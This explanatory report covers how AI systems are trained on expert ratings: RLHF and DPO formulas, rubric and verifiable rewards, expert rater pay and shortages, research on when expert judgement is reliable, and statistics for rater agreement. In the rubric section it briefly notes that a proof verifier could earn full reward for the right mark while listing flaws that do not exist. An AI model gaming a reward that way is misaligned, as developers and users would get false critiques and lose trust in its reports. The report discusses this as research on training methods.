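# Training AI on expert ratings in specialised domains: proteins, mathematics, law, medicine and other fields

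## How do human ratings train an AI system?

In training on human ratings, people called raters compare or score an AI system's outputs, and its developers then adjust the system to produce more of what the raters favoured. Most of this work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns from a very large body of text to continue any passage plausibly. It can then produce many answers to a question. Ratings help it favour the answer a physician would give a patient or the proof a mathematician would accept, which the first stage does little to teach.

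Few people can judge a legal brief or a research proof, whereas almost anyone can choose the nicer of two birthday poems. The experts who can do it charge a lot, miss errors and disagree with each other. Some scientific systems, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein, need hardly any human opinion because they learn mostly from measured or computed data. Other systems depend a good deal on the raters' judgement, so it helps to know exactly where that judgement enters their training.

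### From a choice to a changed model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate these answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine of the model's answers. A single ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

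The usual reason for asking a contractor to choose between answers, rather than write a better one, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Choices are also more consistent than scores. Two raters may give the same answer a 7 and a 5, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents pairwise comparison as the remedy for this inconsistency.

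A pile of choices is not yet something that a computer can maximise. To get a number, developers train a reward model, usually a second language model whose output is a single score for an answer. They connect scores to choices with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If the reward model gives answer A a 2 and answer B a 1, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would again give 73%, because only the difference matters. A high reward by itself therefore doesn't show that an answer is good. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer in the data is often just better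 than the alternatives, and all of them may be wrong.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its predictions to match the raters' choices. For each pair, they compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training lowers the total penalty over all pairs. The resulting model can then score answers that no person has seen, though with limited accuracy. OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose ratings they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

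In the last stage the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (OpenAI used one called proximal policy optimisation, PPO) shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all. The raters' influence now runs entirely through the reward model, which is reliable only on text of the sort that raters judged. To keep the language model near such text, the developers subtract a penalty from each reward:

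β × ln(new probability of the answer / starting probability of the answer)

The constant β sets how tightly the penalty holds the model to its starting point.

The effect was large enough that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences. However, both results measure preference, which is what the training maximised. Ouyang and colleagues report that the model still made up facts and accepted false premises in questions.

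Ratings can also become less useful as models change. Each model has its own writing style, and Lambert reports that preference data works best when the rated answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Developers who want expert judgement in a new model may have to collect new ratings from experts.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about RLHF with the penalty above: the best possible model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), with a rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving that equation for the reward gives

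r = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term takes a great deal of computation. But it is the same for two answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. The formula then predicts the rater's choice using only probabilities from the language model and its starting version. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the pairs, with the same penalty they would otherwise use to fit a reward model.

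If β = 0.1 and training has so far made the preferred answer 20 times as probable as at the start and the rejected one half as probable, their implied rewards are 0.30 and −0.07. The predicted chance that the rater would choose the preferred answer is then 59%. Further updates raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one, and they are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

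In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO on summaries and short dialogues. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and steadier to train. The rater's task stays the same, but the developer no longer gets a separate model for scoring new answers.

### Four signals on one short proof

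A trainer can use four signals. One is a pairwise choice, for example between two proofs that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

*Proof A.* Let the numbers be 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, with m and n integers. Their sum is 2m + 2n + 2 = 2(m + n + 1), which is even.

*Proof B.* An odd number has the form 2k + 1. The sum of two odd numbers is (2k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), which is even.

Proof B reads smoothly, its algebra is right and the claim is true. But it uses the same k for both numbers, so it only covers cases where they are equal, such as 3 + 3, and not 3 + 5.

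| Signal | Source of the judgement | Proof A | Proof B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | A rater compares the two | Chosen | Rejected |
| Absolute score (0, 0.5 or 1) | A rater marks each alone | 1 | 0 or 0.5 |
| Rubric score | A rater or LLM judge checks each criterion | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Verifiable reward | A proof checker runs | 1 | 0 |

The pairwise label doesn't record the rater's reason. A rater who chose A because it was tidy would have produced the same label as one who spotted the flaw in B. A rater who missed the shared k might well choose B because it starts by explaining what an odd number is.

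The table's absolute score uses the scale of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal error or critical gap. Two competent graders could disagree on whether the shared k is a slip of notation or a fatal error. DeepSeek used the experts' marks to train a verifier, a reward model that writes a criticism of a proof and then a mark. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its mark and the expert's. Its marks then served as the reward for a second model, which wrote proofs. The verifier could get full reward for the right mark even if the flaws it listed did not exist, so DeepSeek also asked experts to rate the criticisms.

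A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points. One for this proof might give 2 points for writing both numbers in the form "twice an integer plus one", 3 for showing that the sum is twice an integer and 1 for stating the conclusion, with a negative criterion worth 4 for treating the two numbers as equal. Under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an answer's score is the points for the desired criteria it meets and the undesired ones it avoids, divided by the total points available. Proof A gets 10/10 and Proof B 6/10. Proof B's score is high for a proof that fails, entirely because of the weights. Raising the negative criterion from 4 points to 14 would lower it to 6/20. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call a rubric of yes-or-no items atomic. The judge decides only whether each criterion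 holds, not to what degree, so the expert's view of how much each one matters has to go into the points.

The verifiable reward comes from a program's check rather than a person's opinion of the proof. *Tulu 3* (2024), which named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", gives a fixed reward when a program confirms the answer and 0 otherwise. For proofs, the program can be Lean, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step of a formal proof. Lean would reject Proof B at the point where it uses the same k for both numbers. Someone must still translate the claim into Lean's language, and *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) notes that in general only human experts can confirm that the translation has the same meaning as the original. If the translator wrote "a + a is even for every odd a", Lean would accept Proof B. A simpler check, which only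 compares the final answer with a known one, suits problems that end in a number but is useless here because both proofs end in the same true sentence.

The last two signals are closely related. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

Reliability is how consistent ratings are, between raters or for one rater over time. Validity is how well ratings reflect the quality they are meant to measure. If ten raters all overlook the shared k in Proof B, their ratings are perfectly reliable but have no validity on that point.

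### From crowd workers to specialists

Early public collections of general preference data relied on crowd workers or volunteers with limited quality control, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes their quality as poor. Some later collections used the language model GPT-4 as the rater, so the quality of the data depended on GPT-4's accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that as people gave models harder tasks, useful feedback came to require deep knowledge of the subject. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models. The hiring is only indirect evidence that expert ratings help, since it shows what the laboratories expect from the ratings, not how much the ratings help.

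AI laboratories also turned to written criteria partly because of dissatisfaction with ratings. A report by The Verge and New York Magazine describes a worry in the industry that progress would stall. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* excerpts the report, and *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* by 科技迷M (2026) gives it in Chinese. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis, so the laboratories paid professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

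*This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes the work through the example of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions from her own practice, phrased as a patient or a doctor would phrase them. Experts at Mercor, the company she works with, grade the answers against a rubric that they wrote after consulting others in their field, and training steers the model towards answers that get good grades. A rubric makes more use of scarce expertise than a pairwise choice, which covers only two answers, because an LLM judge can apply the finished rubric to every new answer the model gives to that prompt during training.

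Gunjal and colleagues tested this on medical questions. They trained a small open model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others. When the reward was a mark from 1 to 10 that an LLM judge gave without a rubric, the trained model scored 23.9%. When the judge also had the physicians' rubric, the model scored 34.8%. Rubrics that another language model wrote from a reference answer did about as well (35.9%), and rubrics it wrote without one did worse (32.0%). A trustworthy answer from an expert therefore seems to help as much as a rubric from one. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them. In a parallel experiment in science, scored on a multiple-choice test, training with rubrics improved results by at most 7% in relative terms over training without them.

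Specialists cost more than other AI trainers. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for physicians and $60 to $150 for lawyers, against an average of $31 for AI trainers generally, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, though the company has a commercial interest in reporting high demand. Rubrics also don't settle questions of taste. Gold reports that Mercor once hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon to write rubrics for jokes and found that people disagree about what is funny.

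### What is public

Outsiders can inspect very little of this data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Standard contracts with data vendors often forbid releasing it. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that the contractors work under heavy non-disclosure agreements. They may not know whom they work for. Managers told one Mercor worker in the Verge report only that the model she worked on belonged to "the client". As a result, Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*, outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its raters received. Public rubrics from human experts are also scarce, which is why Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of theirs.

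HelpSteer3-Preference, from the chip maker NVIDIA, is one of the largest recent public collections of human preferences. It holds 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Only 4,918 of the comparisons are in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where raters needed a relevant degree, and law and medicine have no subsets of their own. Three to five people rated each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3 and gave a short reason. NVIDIA then kept the three closest ratings for each pair and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, so the published set leaves out the pairs that raters disagreed on most.

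## What makes an AI output hard for an expert to judge?

How hard an AI output is to judge depends largely on six properties of the task: whether an outside check exists, how long the true outcome takes to learn and how much it costs to obtain, how long a careful reading takes, how few people are qualified, whether the profession shares a standard, and how easily a wrong answer looks right. Some of these properties come from psychological research on expertise, which long predates chatbots. The others have more to do with the practical difficulties of paying scarce experts to read.

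### When experts judge well

By the early 1990s, psychologists who studied decision-making kept finding poor judgement in experienced professionals, while cognitive scientists kept finding remarkable skill. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that the two groups had studied different kinds of work. The decision researchers had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and the cognitive scientists at fields whose subject matter is static, such as physics. The evidence he reviewed showed real expertise in astronomers, chess masters, mathematicians, accountants and livestock judges, among others. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did some parts of their work well and other parts badly.

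Shanteau then looked for task features that separated the two lists. Experts tended to do well when the thing they judged didn't change, when it was an object rather than a person's behaviour, and when they repeated the same task often and got feedback on the result. It also helped if they could break the problem into parts or had some objective analysis available. An AI's answer fits this description in one respect, since the text doesn't change while a physician reads it. But the patient's condition may well change, and a legal argument's success depends on a judge who hasn't yet decided.

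In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions are met. The environment must be regular, meaning that the signs an expert can see have a stable relation to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. They agreed on these conditions after several years of comparing their views, although Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong and Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders.

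Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how they knew. A stock trader gets plenty of practice but has almost no regular patterns to learn, because share prices already reflect any public information that would help to predict them. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where skill improves a player's odds but doesn't win every hand. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and he gave them the disease because he didn't wash his hands.

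The need for feedback is a problem for AI raters who work on invented cases. Cardiologists on Scale AI's platform Outlier design complex heart cases and then rank a model's answers, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). An invented patient never gets better or worse, so the cardiologists cannot find out which answer would have helped. They learned their skills on real patients, and some of those skills may not carry over to rating.

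Kahneman and Klein had different hunches about how often professional intuition is unskilled. Kahneman tended to see people's resistance to formulas that replace human judgement as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the formulas. A review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that formulas predicted better than clinicians in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Both men accepted these results but attributed them to noisy, irregular tasks and did not take them as proof that clinicians are inept.

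They also had different people in mind when they discussed the limits of expertise. Klein thought of experts who notice that a case is strange, and of engineers and weather forecasters who refuse to answer questions outside their field. Kahneman thought of finance professionals and psychotherapists who know a great deal about a company or a patient and confidently make predictions that this knowledge can't support. Which group a rater resembles matters a good deal. Klein's experts may be cautious partly because mistakes put them personally at risk. Raters face much less personal risk, and they usually lose pay if they decline a task.

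### The six properties

In the table, "low" always means easier to judge. The cut-offs are rough conventions for sorting tasks.

| Property | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of an outside check | A program, measurement or answer key settles the whole output | A check covers part of the output, or costs too much to run on most outputs | Only opinions are available |
| Late or costly outcome | Known within days, at little cost | Known within months, or at considerable cost | Known after years, only through serious harm, or never |
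| Reading time | Minutes | Hours | Days or longer |
| Scarcity of qualified people | Many thousands, for example everyone with a common degree | Hundreds, or a few thousand specialists | A few dozen or fewer |
| Lack of a shared standard | Practitioners use the same criteria and mostly agree | They share criteria but weigh them differently | They disagree about what counts as good |
| Hidden errors | Most errors show on a first reading | Most show when a specialist checks each step | Specialists often miss them even when they check |

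A profession can be at different levels for different tasks. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. Their example is auditors, who judge hard data such as unpaid invoices well but do much worse with signs of fraud. Each level in the table therefore applies to a task, such as checking a drug dose, and a level for a whole field is only a rough average.

An outside check is available at the time of rating and settles whether an output is right without relying on opinion. Partial checks are common. For example, the proof checker Lean cannot confirm that a formal claim matches the original one.

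The true outcome is known only after someone follows the advice, files the brief or runs the experiment. If that takes a long time, the result arrives too late to train the current model or to help raters correct their own habits. Some outcomes are weak evidence even when they come quickly. Most coughs, for example, clear up whatever a chatbot recommended. A task whose result depends largely on luck belongs at "high" even if the result is known within a week.

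Reading time matters because Kahneman and Klein's warnings concern intuition, meaning judgement that comes to mind without deliberate work. A rater with enough time can check an answer line by line and rely much less on intuition, but raters do not always get that time. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert with the pseudonym Victoria describes a project for a leading AI laboratory on which the client sharply cut the time for each task, and she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that ran over. Raters on these terms lose pay if careful reading takes them past the limit.

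As models improve, easier questions stop being informative, and fewer people are qualified to judge the answers to the harder ones. Osvald Nitski, a product manager at Mercor, says in Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* that software engineers now need experience in a niche programming language or very strong scores in coding contests. For some projects, Mercor looks for particular people by name. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the company Surge AI, has designed problems he was sure no model would solve for two years, then watched ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

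Where a profession lacks a shared standard, hiring better experts doesn't remove the disagreement. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that when the company tried to teach a model to be funny, it needed experts in each region's humour because humour varies by region. Using local experts splits one hard rating task into many smaller ones, each with fewer qualified people.

Hidden errors are the hardest property to assess, because errors that everybody misses don't show up in the ratings. Even capable people can miss simple errors, as a well-known puzzle shows. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer,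 as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, although adding the two prices exposes the mistake. They add that people's confidence often depends on how coherent the information is rather than on its quality. A language model's answer is usually very coherent, so it can inspire confidence even when it starts from a false premise.

The properties also affect one another. If an easy check can show whether the whole output is correct, most of the other properties matter little. Without such a check, long reading times and a shortage of qualified people combine to raise the cost of each rating, and a hidden error can go unnoticed for years if the outcome arrives late.

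*The moderating effects of problem characteristics* argues that experts outperform novices most on moderately structured problems and least on those with very high or very low structure, so experts aren't necessarily most useful on the hardest tasks. In its experiment, which used a moderately ill-structured problem, experts relied on fewer but more informative pieces of information than novices did, and their judgements were more accurate and varied less. On a fully structured task, a novice with a checklist can do nearly as well as an expert. On a highly unstructured task, there may be nothing for experts to learn that would improve their judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study of political forecasting in which highly educated specialists predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

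### Who does the rating

Several companies recruit experts and supply their work to AI laboratories. Mercor, among the largest, says it hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and Foody says its network now exceeds 100,000. Gold reports that Mercor hires mostly software engineers, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Some laboratories also recruit directly. Fast Company Middle East cites reports that OpenAI hired more than 100 former bankers.

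Many of these raters do the work alongside another job or because they have too little other work. A Wall Street Journal article that Mint reprinted describes a lawyer with her own practice who rates during slow months, and a motoring journalist who lost his job after more than 20 years and now spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising AI-written news. Fortune (2026) reports that some contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. A busy surgeon at the top of her field probably has less reason to sign up, so the available raters may not be typical of their professions.

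The work also tends to involve difficult material. Dagens PS describes experts who write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Experts who are reliable on routine questions therefore spend much of their time on unusual ones, where they may be less reliable.

Candidates usually begin with an automated video interview. Bianet reports that the software assesses the technical depth of their answers and how they speak, including pace and filler words. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. That low rate doesn't mean the interview picks good raters, since a person can explain cardiology fluently and still overlook a wrong dose in a long paragraph. Checks continue after hiring. Matt Fitzpatrick, chief executive of the training company Invisible Technologies, told Fast Company Middle East that AI companies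 often order data from several suppliers and compare the results.

Some raters let an AI do the judging. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to criticise AI. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some of them doing it, but she gave no number in the article. When this happens, an expensive rating recorded under a physician's name is actually an LLM's opinion. The data can also look better than it is, because two raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree and share its mistakes. Accusations of cheating can themselves be wrong, or at least disputed. Dagens PS mentions a worker who denied cheating and lost an account with $3,000 of unpaid work in it.

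### Pay and shortage

Mercor has put its average hourly pay at above $85 in late 2025, $111 on its website and about $125 in an interview with Foody. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* gives the company's figure as about $105. Mercor's competitor Micro1 says it pays around $100 an hour on average and that about 70% of its experts earn between $70 and $210.

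Advertised rates vary far more. *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rate on each platform for the four weeks to 4 December 2026. It comes from AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks the platforms' advertisements. The table lists the rate card's lowest and highest medians alongside some individual offers.

| Field | Platform medians per hour, from AITraining.jobs | Individual offers per hour |
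|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 at Invisible, $180 at Handshake AI | Up to $180 for US physicians at Outlier, per Infobae; up to $350 for a psychiatry expert at Mercor, per Al Bayan |
| Law | $20 at RWS TrainAI Community, $141 at IXO | Up to $400 for a civil rights attorney, per PYMNTS |
| Finance and accounting | $18 at Volga Partners, $180 at Surge AI | $300 to $500 for investment bankers at Surge AI, per Al Bayan |
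| Software | $30 at Rise Data Labs, $110 at IXO | Up to $120 for software engineers, per PYMNTS |

Part of the pay gap reflects where the platforms hire. But even among roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance, the median offer is $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. With gaps that wide, high pay is weak evidence of how well someone judges AI outputs. These figures are all offers, and contractors may earn less once they count unpaid waiting time.

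The cost of an expert judgement is the hourly rate multiplied by the reading time. A physician on $180 an hour who needs ten minutes to judge an answer costs $30 per judgement. For mathematics and science roles open to US residents, the median rate across platforms is $90 an hour. At that rate, one person's opinion on a proof that takes two eight-hour days to read would cost $1,440. For 33,000 judgements, the number of prompts in OpenAI's ranking data for InstructGPT, the total would be about $1 million for the physician's answers and $47.5 million for the proofs. A second opinion on each item would double both totals.

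Evidence of the expert shortage that Mercor reports comes mainly from companies that sell experts' time. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. The same post announces a $750 million investment in his company. Workers describe something closer to a surplus of experts. Bianet found people with PhDs who could not get a contract. On Victoria's project, the workforce tripled, other raters took new tasks within seconds, and her billable time fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks.

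Both accounts could be true if the shortage is of particular specialists at particular times. Fitzpatrick says that a client may ask for 50 experts in, say, computational biology overnight and expect usable data within a week. Demand for a speciality can also fall quickly. Al Bayan reports that projects in a field shrink once a model has learned the skill, and quotes a speech and language consultant whose help was needed much less after a few weeks. As a result, people who might have become good raters may not get enough practice.

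### What a credential leaves open

Recruiters advertise their experts' credentials because clients can check them quickly. Surge AI's website, for example, mentions Supreme Court litigators and Oxford linguists. A credential does exclude people who could not follow the material, but otherwise it mostly shows that someone once passed an examination or did a job, and rating is a different task. A good trial lawyer has practised persuading judges but may never have compared four versions of the same memo to find an error they all share.

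In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce, and contrast this with research that identifies experts by credentials or reputation. Klein's own field often relies on reputation, which he and Kahneman defend up to a point. They argue that colleagues can tell an excellent fire captain from a mediocre one with the same years of service because they have seen how their fires turned out. Nobody has observed most AI raters in this way. Victoria's team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing instructions, so she had little chance to learn from her mistakes.

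Skilled experts can be inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment from 1970 in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, estimating how much weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. Its only advantage was that it applied the same weights every time. The clinicians' qualifications didn't show how consistent they were, and their confidence would have been a poor guide too. To find out whether a cardiologist rates well, a developer has to test her on answers whose faults it already knows, and repeat some of them to check that her ratings are consistent.

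## How can the quality of expert ratings be measured?

Testing raters on answers with known faults takes work, because someone has to establish the faults first. Most projects start with the easier step of having two or more people rate the same items and counting how often the ratings match. This measures reliability, not validity. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) warns that raters may agree because their instructions are biased or too simple, and may disagree because an item is ambiguous. Tight deadlines can also raise agreement, since hurried raters fall back on superficial judgements.

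### Correcting agreement for chance

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It's hard to interpret on its own, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Two people who each pass 90% of items at random will agree on 82% of them. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

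kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative when raters agree less often than chance.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had experienced olympiad contestants mark about 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. Across the whole collection, 43% of proofs were correct. If each judge passes 43% at random, both will pass a proof 18.5% of the time (0.43²) and both will fail it 32.5% of the time (0.57²), so Pe is 0.51. Then

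kappa = (0.904 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.80

The judges' agreement was therefore about 80% of the way from chance to perfect. Under a common set of labels from 1977, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". James notes that these thresholds are not universally accepted. They also don't take into account what the ratings are for. A kappa of 0.6 may be high enough for ranking jokes but far too low for checking drug doses.

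Other designs need other statistics.

| Statistic | Ratings it suits | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Labels from two raters | Matching items / all items |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels from two raters | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) |
| Fleiss' kappa | Labels from three or more raters, the same number for each item | As above, with Po averaged over all pairs of raters and Pe taken from the pooled labels |
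| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels, ranks or scores from any number of raters, with gaps allowed | 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Scores from two or more raters | Variance between items / total variance |

For Fleiss' kappa, a two-to-one vote among three raters counts as one-third agreement, because one of the three pairs of raters agrees. Krippendorff's alpha suits projects in which each specialist rates only some of the items. The analyst decides how much each disagreement counts. If differences are squared, the disagreement between ratings of 7 and 5 counts four times as much as that between 7 and 6.

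The ICC has several variants, which can give quite different results for the same ratings. Suppose physicians score a chatbot's answers from 1 to 10, and differences between the answers account for a variance of 4, differences in the physicians' strictness for 1, and noise for 3. The ICC for one physician's score is 4/8, or 0.50. If the developer only cares about the order of the answers, strictness is left out and the ICC is 4/7, or 0.57. For the average of three physicians' scores, the variances from strictness and noise fall to a third, and the ICC is 0.75. James reports that medical and psychological research often treats values above 0.75 as strong, so the same ratings can look mediocre or nearly strong depending on the variant. An ordinary correlation coefficient is a poor substitute, because a physician who always scores two points below her colleague correlates perfectly with him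 even though they never give the same score.

### When almost everything passes

Suppose two raters each pass 97 of 100 answers and agree on 94. Chance agreement is then 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942, so kappa is −0.03. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. In the scenarios in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox becomes evident once one label applies to more than about 60% of items.

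Each rater failed three answers and they disagreed on six, so they never failed the same answer, which is why kappa is near zero. If the developer wants to use the ratings to find bad answers, that kappa is fair and the 94% agreement is misleading.

In this range, however, one or two answers can change kappa greatly. If the two raters had failed one answer in common, they would have agreed on 96 answers and kappa would have been 0.31. With two in common, it would have been 0.66. Kappa also depends heavily on the proportion of good answers. Two raters who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, have a kappa of 0.81 when half of the answers are good and 0.33 when 97% are. A difference in kappa between two projects may therefore reflect only the proportion of bad answers in each, rather than the raters' skill.

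A popular alternative is AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of passes. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* applied both statistics to diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. One pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so its agreement was "moderate" by kappa but "substantial" by AC1 on the 1977 labels. However, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls those labels inappropriate for AC1, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

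AC1 is worse for anyone looking for rare errors, because it gives a score of 0.94 to the two raters who never failed the same answer. It's safer to publish the counts behind any coefficient, including how many items both raters passed, how many both failed and how many they disagreed on. Many projects publish much less. James cites a review of 591 language datasets which found that many papers reported kappa-type statistics without accounting for skewed labels or sample size.

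### From agreement to an error rate

A developer mostly wants to know how often a label is wrong, and Dekoninck and colleagues estimate this from their 90.4% agreement. If each judge errs on a share p of proofs, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p of about 5%. With roughly 500 proofs marked twice, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 3.5% to 6.5%.

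The equation assumes that a judge is equally likely to err on a sound proof and on a flawed one. That is doubtful, because Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements came from errors that a judge had overlooked. Suppose instead that judges never fail a sound proof but miss a share m of the flawed ones. If 57% of proofs are flawed, the judges disagree when exactly one of them notices the flaw:

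0.096 = 0.57 × 2m(1 − m)

Now m is about 9%. The judges still get about 5% of all proofs wrong, but every error consists of marking a flawed proof correct. Roughly one in nine of the proofs that a judge marks correct is therefore flawed, which is much more worrying than the 5% figure for anyone who plans to train a model on those proofs.

Both calculations also assume that the judges err independently. But some flaws are harder to see than others, and a flaw that both judges miss counts as agreement. If one proof in ten had a flaw that no judge would notice, the judges could still agree 90.4% of the time while the true error rate was about 15%.

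Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show that the rate at which raters agree limits how accurate they can be, even when their errors are not independent. They assume only that a rater is at least as likely to be right on items that another rater gets right as on items in general. This is plausible for proofs, since easy ones tend to be easy for everybody. Two raters agree whenever both are right, so the product of their accuracies cannot exceed their rate of agreement. If two equally accurate judges agree on 90.4% of proofs, each can be at most 95.1% accurate (the square root of 0.904), so each has an error rate of at least 4.9%. Agreement alone sets no upper limit on the error rate, because two judges who share every mistake agree perfectly.

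### Choosing between answers or scoring each one

Raters are supposed to be more consistent when they choose between two answers than when they score them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 students from a graduate computer science course, who rated 720 pairs of chatbot responses from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. In one task, the students scored each response by itself from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, picked one or neither, and recorded whether the one they picked was a little or much better. Two students rated each pair, each using both formats.

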